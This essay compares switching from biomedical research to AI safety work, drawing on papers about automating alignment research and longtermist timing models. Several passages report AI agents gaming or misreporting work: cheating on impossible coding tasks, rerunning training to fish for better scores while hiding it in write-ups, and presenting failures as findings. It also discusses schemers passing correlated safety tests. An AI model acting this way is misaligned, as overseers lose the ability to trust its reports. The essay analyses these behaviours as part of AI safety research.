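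The estimate also assumes that the newcomers are as good as the people already there. An excellent biologist may make a mediocre machine-learning researcher, but could work on AI risk without becoming one. Work on Anthropic's biology filters requires someone who can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones, and after months of work the filters still block too many harmless ones. In the post that Ryan describes, Anthropic also recommends that subject experts help design safety tests, and a biologist could be useful there fairly soon.

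### Whether safety work speeds up AI

An AI that reliably does what people want is easier to sell, and the company that sells it can spend the money on building a more powerful one. Safety researchers may therefore be speeding up the development of the AI they worry about. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its current use of Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks. 80,000 Hours considers jobs at leading AI companies an important option, but warns that some of these jobs do harm.

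Amodei replies that a company at the frontier can show that AI can be built responsibly and so raise the standard for the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top". A company that had fallen behind would have less influence. This argument has some merit, but the rivals who advertise looser biology filters are not raising their standards.

A better reply is that one person's safety work probably speeds up AI only a little compared with how much good it does. Suppose that 20,000 people are building powerful AI and will finish in five years. One more person working on it full-time would bring it forward by about two hours (five years divided by 20,000). If losing a month of preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, losing two hours adds about 0.0003 points. The safety researcher in the earlier example cut the risk by 0.0005 points, so the work would do more good than harm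 even if it helped capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities job.

However, if the researcher's direct effect were half as big, the same speed-up would make the work harmful on balance. But most safety research speeds up capabilities much less than that. Investigating an incident or testing for hidden misbehaviour does little to make a model more powerful, and may delay its release. Someone who trains a company's next model to follow instructions has more reason to worry that their work does more harm than good.

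## Whether AI will do the safety research too

The biologist who switches to safety research may be moving from one field that AI is about to take over to another. A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence predicts that AI will replace tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of much better ones. If so, AI companies could put similar numbers to work on alignment, and one person's earlier work would hardly matter. Clatterbuck's essay for Rethink Priorities points out that the argument for leaving other problems to AI also implies that "AI will solve AI".

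This objection sets premise 4 against premise 2, which relies on the same reasoning about cures.

### Safety methods have a deadline

The usual reply is that safety research, unlike a cure, may be useless if it comes late. Suppose the biologist would find a cure in year 8 and AI would find it in year 10. If we leave the work to AI, patients go without the cure for two more years, but everyone who falls ill after year 10 still gets it. Now suppose we need a way to tell whether an AI is deceiving its makers, and someone first relies on a dangerous AI in year 9. A method found in year 8 can prevent a catastrophe, but by year 10 the catastrophe may already have killed everyone.

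A safety method that arrives early therefore makes a difference only if the deadline falls within the time gained. If a researcher finds the method six months before AI would have, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, there is a 5% chance that those six months matter. The objection still partly holds, because cutting the head start to three months would halve that chance, just as it would halve the value of the biologist's cure. The Δp in the earlier comparison should count only what a researcher adds before AI could have done the same work. If AI would do 80% of that work in time anyway, Δp falls from five in a million to one in a million.

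The reply is much stronger when the AI that could do the safety research is also the AI we are worried about. We can't use that AI's own research to establish that it is trustworthy, so people, or weaker AIs that people already trust, have to do that research first.

People don't have to do everything, though. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of AI agents. People first check that one agent isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. That agent then helps them check a slightly more capable one, which helps with the next, and so on. If this works, someone who spends 2027 designing a way to align the fifth agent is in the biologist's position, because the fourth agent could do that work.

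In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a similar target, which he calls an "alignment MVP" after a start-up's minimum viable product. It is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that it can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence and is probably much easier. He also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could do expert alignment research. This supports the objection, because such help would then probably be available for some time before a disaster.

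Whether people could make good use of that time depends partly on how much AI speeds up each kind of research. Suppose that, at human speed, developing a dangerous AI and learning how to make it safe would each take five years. If AI then makes capabilities research ten times faster but safety research only three times faster, the dangerous system is ready in 6 months and the safety work in 20. To have the safety work ready in time, people would have to hold the system back for 14 months or finish 70% of the safety work before the speed-up began. If AI sped up both equally, they would finish together and today's safety research would matter much less.

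### How well AI does research now

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI has already taken over a good part of AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he reports that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI systems. Anthropic sells such systems, but his claim about coding fits the other evidence. AI has done much worse on tests that require completing a whole research project.

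In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. One question, from researchers at UK AISI, was close to safety research because it concerned how to control the "personas" a language model takes on.

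The researchers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines, but their judgement was poor. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. They also left more than half of their model budgets unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the researchers gave it one of the questions.

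The agents also had an AI referee, which rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision and identified many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. This could mean AI is better at judging research than at doing it, which would be good news for safety. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

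In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI set a narrower task. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

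The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Fable 5 and Sol both repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper during training, got the best score of the models by rebuilding part of the paper's method without saying where it came from, but it still fell short of the paper's result.

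Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and the authors who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier. But the newest models still seem to fall short. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

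These results seem surprising given AI's successes in mathematics. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof step by step, while an agent has no similar way to find out that it has chosen the wrong experiment.

However, the failures aren't a reason to choose safety research over biology. An agent that misjudges experiments on language models will probably misjudge experiments on mice, so cures from AI would be delayed too. The biologist has a reason to switch only if safety research is harder to hand over to AI than medical research is.

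### Why safety research is risky to hand over

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge the results. In some work, such as much of capabilities research, they only have to see whether a number went up. In sciences such as biology, they can run experiments and check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

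A lot of alignment research consists of experiments, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about letting AI do those. AI could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to check the conceptual work. He also expects market forces to solve part of the problem. Companies can't automate drug discovery or business planning without checking AI's research, so they will probably put a lot of effort into doing that.

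A mistake in a safety assessment can do much more harm than a mistake in biology. If AI proposes a useless drug, a trial will probably show that it doesn't work. If AI wrongly concludes that its successor is safe, the company may release the successor before anyone notices the error. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that capabilities researchers can also recover from failure and try again, so their work may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort goes into automating alignment.

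Bowkis and colleagues think that having AI do safety research could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't scheming. Developers train AI on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. AI can also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

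They offer this mainly as an argument, and nobody has shown that AI's safety research contains more hidden errors than people's. But today's models do cheat when a task is too hard. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. METR ran into the same problem when estimating the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports an estimate of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

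#### Ten tests with the same flaw

Correct research can also mislead people if they combine it badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new AI isn't scheming but all depend on the same assumption.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Before testing, there is a 10% chance that the AI is scheming. An AI that isn't scheming passes every test, and a schemer passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. An AI that has passed them all is then very unlikely to be a schemer:

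(0.1 × 1/1,024) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.01%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a schemer passes everything. The chance that a schemer passes all ten tests is now just over 20%, and the result becomes

(0.1 × 0.2008) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2008) ≈ 2.2%

That is about 200 times as high. Another thousand tests based on the same assumption would leave the risk above 2%.

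AI will be very good at producing another thousand safety tests. Finding and checking the assumption behind them all would reduce the risk much more. An AI might do that too, but copies of one model have the same training and are likely to have the same blind spots. Human researchers also share assumptions, so the best checkers would be people and AIs with different backgrounds.

### When to do which work

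In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when different kinds of safety work are most useful. He warned against doing detailed research too early, because it is hard to see what a distant danger will look like. A researcher might choose the wrong problem, or do work that later tools would make easy. Ord thought such research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

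Other work is better done early. Changing a bad plan helps more if there is more time to follow the new one, and a new skill is useful for longer if you learn it sooner. An hour spent recruiting people might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. Ord thought work of this kind could be worth ten times as much if done early. Research that has to be done in sequence may also need an early start, though he was less sure how early.

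Ord relied on surveys that gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers. If Patel's date of 2030 is right, there is little time left for recruits to find more recruits, and it is much easier to see what the dangerous systems will look like. Most of Ord's reasons for putting off direct research are therefore weaker now, but his point about later tools is stronger, because the tool that might make today's work easy is close.

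Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked which arrival dates safety researchers should prepare for. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work then does more good where the total will be small, and the total will be smaller if AI comes soon. In his first model, the value of preparing for early AI, relative to late AI, is

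(relative probability) × (relative usefulness of today's work) × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is soon)

"Soon" meant within 20 years, and "late" meant the 50 years after that. The medians of colleagues' guesses gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for late AI, although the colleagues thought early AI much less likely. A second model, in which today's work attracts more work later, gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favoured preparing for late AI.

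Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the 50 years afterwards would replace 0.22 with 1. The two results become 15 and 3, so preparing for early AI comes out ahead in both models. The other numbers are also out of date and were only guesses by a handful of people, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact results. But the reasoning applies well to the deferral objection. If AI arrives late, improving AI assistants will already have helped with the safety work for decades, and what the biologist does in 2027 will probably matter little.

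Preparing for the earliest date powerful AI could arrive isn't always best. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that work to prevent an AI takeover probably does the most good if powerful AI is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work doing best towards the shorter end of that range.

The fullest discussion of what to leave to later AI is *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), also published by Forethought, a research organisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider problems other than misalignment, including new weapons, dictatorships that use AI to keep power, and the rights of digital beings. They argue that people can't leave all of these to superintelligent AI. Some will arise before it can help, and some opportunities to act will close early. Some solutions take years to put in place, however good the advice. It may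 also be easier to agree on some rules before anyone knows who will benefit. For example, countries might share out resources in space more fairly while none of them can reach most of those resources.

### What AI will probably redo

Someone choosing safety work today can ask whether AI would do it well enough before people need it. My own rough answers are these:

| Work done now | Would AI do it in time? | Main reason |
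|---|---|---|
| Writing code for safety experiments | Probably | Agents can already do most of it |
| Improving a model's score on an existing safety test | Probably | A computer can check the result |
| Planning in detail how to align a superintelligence | Quite possibly | Later AI will know more about the system |
| Finding out whether a safety test measures the right thing | Perhaps not | People need to know before they trust AI's research |
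| Developing ways to check AI's research | Perhaps not | The same |
| Agreeing on standards and laws | Only partly | AI can draft a law but can't make a parliament pass it |
| Training people to judge safety research | Only partly | AI can teach, but people still need time to learn |

The first row covers much of safety researchers' daily work. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* notes that many alignment tasks are typical software and machine-learning engineering, such as debugging code and finding good data. The results can still be useful, since an experiment that reveals a problem in 2027 may change what companies do in 2028. But AI will probably soon catch up with people whose only relevant skill is writing such code.

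Foundational research has a better chance of lasting if it changes which problems people work on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalled the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and said early foundational work on misalignment had turned out to be very influential. He was there, so he isn't a neutral judge, and we hear less about theories that had little influence. Good human research may also help to train the AI that later takes over this work. Carlsmith worries that alignment is so new that AI will have few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to correct it.

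Researchers can already start testing ways to check research done by AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge an AI's work, with help from other AIs, on tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for anyone else. Researchers can then compare the non-experts' judgments with an expert's to see whether the help made them more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team hide errors in a set of research papers and another team try to find them.

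A biologist could help with the first kind of test straight away, as the expert who knows whether the AI's biology is right. Retraining as an alignment researcher is riskier because it brings its own delay before any useful work. A biologist who starts three years of retraining at the beginning of 2027 will be ready in 2030. That leaves ten years of useful work if AI takes over safety research in 2040, but none if it does so in 2030.

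## Speed against survival when future generations count

In the earlier example of the AI company, we counted only people alive today. Premise 5, that AI going well matters more than getting a cure a little sooner, looks stronger if we also count people who don't exist yet.

On the impersonal view, the wellbeing of all possible future people counts, including those whose existence depends on our choices. Extinction would then do harm both by killing everyone alive and by preventing the lives of everyone who would have come later. A delay in finding a cure would harm only the people who needed it before it came.

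### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, should try to make it more likely that an enormous number of happy people will eventually live on planets around other stars, rather than try to make this happen sooner. Bostrom reaches this conclusion even though he considers the loss from delay extremely large. Very advanced technology could support all these people, so every year of delay loses the lives they could have lived there that year.

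If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally good, delaying technology by a year loses one of those years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds ten million years on average (1% of a billion). Nobody could delay technology for nearly that long. Bostrom thinks realistic delays are years or decades.

By the same calculation, the safety researcher who cut the risk by five in a million added 5,000 years. If AI would have done 80% of that work in time anyway, the researcher still added 1,000 years. The engineer who brought powerful AI forward by two hours added two hours, and a one in four trillion increase in the risk of extinction would cancel that gain.

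Bostrom's conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that a happy year in the distant future is worth as much as one today. If we discounted the future by 1% a year, a billion years would be worth about 100 years of the present, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth one year. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord accepts discounting money, because a dollar does less for people who are richer. He doesn't accept discounting wellbeing itself, and cites evidence that people hardly care when a benefit arrives if it goes to someone else.

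The second assumption is that possible people count. Someone who cares only about people alive now might accept a good deal of risk to get AI sooner. Bostrom examined this case in a 2026 paper. The third assumption is that survival leads to a long, good future. If another catastrophe would probably kill everyone a century later, avoiding this one gains only about a century.

### The future as an area under a curve

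Ord pictures the future as a curve showing the amount of good in the world at each moment. The area under the curve, which is its average height times its length, is the total value of the future. Advancing all kinds of progress by a year shifts the whole curve one year to the left.

Here is a very short future in which each year is better than the last:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
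|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Progress comes a year early, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Progress and the end both come a year early | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none | 14 |

If the end date is fixed, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains a year worth 6. If the end moves forward too, humanity skips the year worth 1 and gets nothing in return. For a small advance of δt years, Ord's approximations are:

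- fixed end: gain ≈ (value of a final year − value of a present year) × δt
- moving end: loss ≈ value of a present year × δt

The death of the sun and an asteroid we can't deflect are both fixed ends. A war fought with future weapons is a moving end, because faster progress brings the weapons sooner. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord doesn't try to settle which kind is more likely. He notes that if the final years are ten times as good as today's, even a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to break even, because a 10% chance of gaining nine years' worth of today's value balances a 90% chance of losing one year's worth.

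If AI causes extinction, developing it sooner would bring extinction sooner. Suppose there is a 10% chance that powerful AI kills everyone soon after it arrives, and otherwise humanity has a billion years, each ten times as good as a year now. Bringing AI forward by a year without changing that 10% gains the equivalent of eight present-day years on average (0.9 × 10 − 1), so accelerating capabilities would be good on these assumptions. But the billion good years are worth ten billion of today's, so accelerating would no longer be good if it raised the risk by even one in a billion.

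Survival does well in these comparisons because its value grows with both how long the future lasts and how good it is at any given time, while the value of an advance grows only with the latter. Ord estimates that for a species with a million years ahead, a one-year advance is roughly as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival looks much easier to achieve, since advancing everything by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year.

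The biologist's treatment wouldn't even advance everything, and its benefit would be temporary. But Ord thinks some things besides survival could improve the whole future. If humanity's values will become fixed at some point, improving them beforehand could make every later year better.

#### Objections from Ord's readers

One reader thought that the suffering of farmed animals outweighs the good in human lives today and that progress will eventually end factory farming. If both are true, we should want to skip the present year. Ord agreed that this could be right, but said it differs greatly from the usual case for progress, whose supporters don't think the world is currently doing more harm than good.

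Another reader objected that nobody can advance everything at once, so the only real choice is which kinds of progress to speed up. Ord replied that the argument still matters for that choice. If advancing all progress would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the other parts must be worse than advancing everything. Those other parts might well include the technologies that could kill us.

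A third doubted that anything we do now still makes a difference after a few centuries. Ord asked readers to imagine that the world in 999 had been exactly as it really was in 1000. We would then expect to have had 2025's technology in 2024, because little about human progress depends on the calendar date. He added that he doesn't count global health projects as advances of this kind and would be surprised if they had a significant permanent effect.

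Ord seems least able to dismiss the objection that societies can't stand still. If a society that stops advancing soon declines, and a declining society is more vulnerable, we need progress to survive. Ord accepts that progress may be better than stagnation, but that is no reason to think a world already making progress would be safer if it moved faster.

### Progress has to stop somewhere

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar conclusion by arguing that progress must slow almost to nothing long before humanity ends. He used economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10^140 times as valuable as all of modern society.

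Our distant descendants will live after progress has run its course, whether that happens a little earlier or a little later. Christiano says that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would make life much better for the people of that century, but in the long run the same things would happen 100 years sooner. He thinks people underrate what growth does for the next few generations, and he found it painful to argue against growth. He would call progress the dominant consideration for anyone who cared only about the next 100, or perhaps 500, years.

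For the longer run, he thinks changing how fast we solve problems relative to how fast we create them is about ten times as important as speeding everything up. He expects faster AI to hugely benefit people alive now, but considers it more important to understand where AI is going.

One of Christiano's readers replied that some dangers will come however fast we progress. Sooner or later an asteroid or a supervolcano will threaten us, and our survival may depend on how advanced we are by then, so reaching safety a year earlier avoids a year of that risk. Christiano accepted the reasoning but put the risk below 0.01% a year, and Ord cites fossil evidence that natural extinction risk is below 0.001% a year.

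Even at 0.01%, one person can't reduce the risk much by speeding up progress. If advancing progress by a year takes a year's work by eight billion people, an average 40-year career advances it by five billionths of a year and cuts the risk by about one in two trillion. A biologist a million times as productive as the average person would cut the risk by one in two million, a tenth as much as the safety researcher would.

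A related objection is that any delay would cause a permanent loss, because a civilisation spreading through space at close to the speed of light would always be a light year further out if it had started a year earlier. But the loss would be small, since one light year adds very little to a region billions of light years across.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024) tries to quantify the dilemma for one danger. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it could also let small groups design deadly viruses sooner. Clancy calls the years once they can do this the "time of perils" and asks whether we would be better off if science had paused for a year.

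Clancy starts with a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. The parent can delay that period by a year, but only by giving up a year of science. Without the delay, the child faces an extra chance d of dying, in which case the grandchild never exists either, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The year of science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The parent should therefore choose the delay only if 2d is more than 0.386%, which means d is more than about 0.2%. In Clancy's fuller models, the threshold is 0.13 to 0.15%.

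Clancy estimates the danger using forecasts from a tournament of 170 people. About half were superforecasters, who had a good record of predicting near-term events, and the rest were experts on particular risks. He infers that engineered pandemics would kill an extra 0.002% of people a year based on the superforecasters' forecasts, or 0.04% based on the experts'. Science easily passes the test with either figure, as long as civilisation survives. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

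The result can change once extinction is possible:

| Forecasters | Yearly chance of extinction in the dangerous period | A pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's world |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years of today's world |

We can roughly check the first row. Clancy's more realistic health model implies that a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the whole world's present wellbeing. If that year also adds a 1 in 625,000 chance of losing the future, the benefit equals the expected loss when the future is worth about 19,000 years of the world's present wellbeing.

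For someone who expects a few good centuries, the pause is therefore the better choice under the experts' forecast but not under the superforecasters'. It is better under both forecasts if the future lasts Bostrom's billion years.

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. People who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. The people most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. But the superforecasters have shown their accuracy on questions about the next few years, and judging technologies that don't exist yet is a different skill. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so their figure is also uncertain.

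Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and then another 50% chance that faster science would get us through the danger sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. He declines to multiply the 6% by the value of the long-run future because he distrusts models so far removed from experience. Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions can't ignore the 6% chance so easily. But Clancy's figures also imply an equal chance that the experts are right and faster science lowers the risk, so even the direction of the overall effect is unclear.

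Clancy's model leaves out risks from AI, and he notes that companies are developing AI largely outside academic science, but AI still affects the result. He assumes that science takes 74 years on average to benefit a typical person, and that each year there is a 2% chance that something, such as powerful AI, makes past trends useless as a guide. So the old trends have a 22% chance of still holding when the benefits arrive. If the yearly chance were 10%, that figure would be 0.04%. The dangerous period in the model begins after only 15 years, so the chance of reaching it under the old trends would fall by a much smaller proportion, from 74% to 21%. Expecting powerful AI soon therefore reduces the expected benefits of faster science more than the expected harms.

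### Getting through the danger faster

In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth could make humanity safer. We may already be rich enough to build technology that could destroy us, but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As people get richer, they value another car or holiday less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first, but people become willing to pay for safety sooner. He adds that if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy, catastrophe may be unavoidable in the end.

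*Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), adds a simpler reason. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which reduces what they call state risk. Goff (2025) describes this as a risk that continues for as long as technology stays at a given level. If a dangerous stage carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 9.5% over 50 years and 4.9% over 25.

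AI mostly poses transition risk, which comes from introducing a new technology and ends once the technology is established. If building powerful AI carries a 10% risk whenever we do it, building it sooner doesn't change that risk, but rushing could increase it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, according to which faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Suppose developers can run a set of dangerous experiments over two years at a risk of 1% a year, and doubling the pace makes each year four times as risky. The total risk is about 2% if they take two years and 4% if they finish in one.

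The newer abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), still concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology but a much weaker one for accelerating AI in particular, because the 2024 paper considers acceleration that doesn't favour any one sector. In an online discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that unsafe AI gains more than safe AI from extra computing power and from having many people work on it at once. If he is right, even general growth could help unsafe AI more than safe AI.

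David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* raises further objections to the original model. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, although most people worried about extinction fear new technology more. It also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, when in fact each country would rather let others pay for safety. And safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version partly answers the first objection by modelling technological risk directly, but it still relies on good policy to increase safety spending.

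### If the danger never ends

Thorstad's main argument is against Bostrom's figure of ten million years. Suppose every century is worth the same and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity can then expect (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is only four if r is 20%. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one extra century, because every later century would still carry the same risk.

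If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth delaying progress by five years, compared with ten million years under Bostrom's assumptions. Thorstad points out that, counterintuitively, pessimism about extinction makes work on preventing it less valuable, because there is less future to save.

The value recovers only if the danger is temporary. Here are some of Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in centuries of today's value:

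| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none of them convincing. The first is Aschenbrenner's. The second is that humanity will become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would cut the risk enough. The third is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but a superintelligent machine that controlled all of Earth would have little difficulty defeating a few colonists on Mars.

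Even if the danger never ends, the biologist may do better to switch to safety research. Raising the chance of survival by five in a million would be worth 0.0025 years of the world's wellbeing, or about 20 million years of life across eight billion people. Suppose the biologist's disease takes two million years of life annually. Bringing the cure forward by 0.30 expected years then saves 600,000 years of life, so safety research is worth more than 30 times as much. If the researcher's effect on survival is 100 times smaller than that guess, the cure is worth three times as much as safety research. On Bostrom's assumptions, safety research would still be worth far more even with the smaller effect.

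### Whether AI could make humanity safe for good

Thorstad says in a footnote that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but that the question is too difficult to address in the paper. Of the reasons to hope that the period will end, this is probably the most important for the choice between AI risk research and medicine. If powerful AI arrives this century and makes later centuries very safe, the dangerous period is short and Thorstad's formula gives survival an enormous value.

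To expect a future of a billion years, humanity would need an average existential risk of about one in ten million per century, while Ord puts today's natural risk alone at one in ten thousand. AI might reduce the risk that far by spotting new diseases within hours, deflecting asteroids and enforcing a ban on dangerous weapons. But it might also keep inventing new weapons, and a single entity powerful enough to enforce a ban on everyone else could become a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe. After Clancy removes scenarios with transformative AI, the tournament experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of a major engineered pandemic will fall by about 70% in the second half of the century, which is far less than the reduction needed.

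This argument doesn't require confidence that AI going well would lead to a long future. If there is a 1% chance that it leads to a billion good years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is still worth 100,000 expected years. The chance of that long future would have to be below about one in two million before the extra percentage point added less than the five years in Thorstad's simple model. People can still reject this conclusion if they refuse to let small chances of enormous benefits decide what they do, as Clancy partly does.

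Lasting safety would also strengthen Aschenbrenner's argument, because every year without it exposes us to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Suppose these carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until safe AI arrives, and building AI carries a 10% risk. Waiting another year for safety research makes sense if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points (0.1% of the 90% chance that AI would have gone well). Waiting is clearly right if the year cuts AI risk from 10% to 9%, but if safety research has stalled and the year would cut it by only 0.01 points, even someone who cares about the next billion years should want AI sooner.

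## Speed against survival for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and powerful AI might have saved many of them. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so it excludes the billion years of descendants that *Astronomical Waste* considers. The main remaining reason for caution is that AI might kill people alive today instead of saving them. Anyone who thinks that risk is small has a strong case for accelerating AI capabilities, since getting powerful AI one day sooner could save up to 170,000 lives.

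Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Slow clinical trials would delay AI's cures whenever AI arrived, so earlier AI would still mean earlier cures.

### Launching now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building powerful AI to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

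He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without AI. With it, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit drops to 33%.

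The 97% depends on giving a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as next year. In later models, Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, makes life after AI twice as good, and lets extra years lose some of their value as a life gets longer. Here is what those assumptions do to the same now-or-never choice:

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
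| 1,400 years with AI, no discounting | 97% |
| 60 years with AI, no discounting | 33% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and extra years lose value | 61% |

Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. The last row includes some of that reluctance, but the acceptable risk of death is still above 50% because the possible gain is much larger than a doubling of remaining life.

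### How long to wait

People could also launch AI later, after safety research has made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which research shrinks it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before AI and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the answer is negative. The formula gives these waits in years:

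| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
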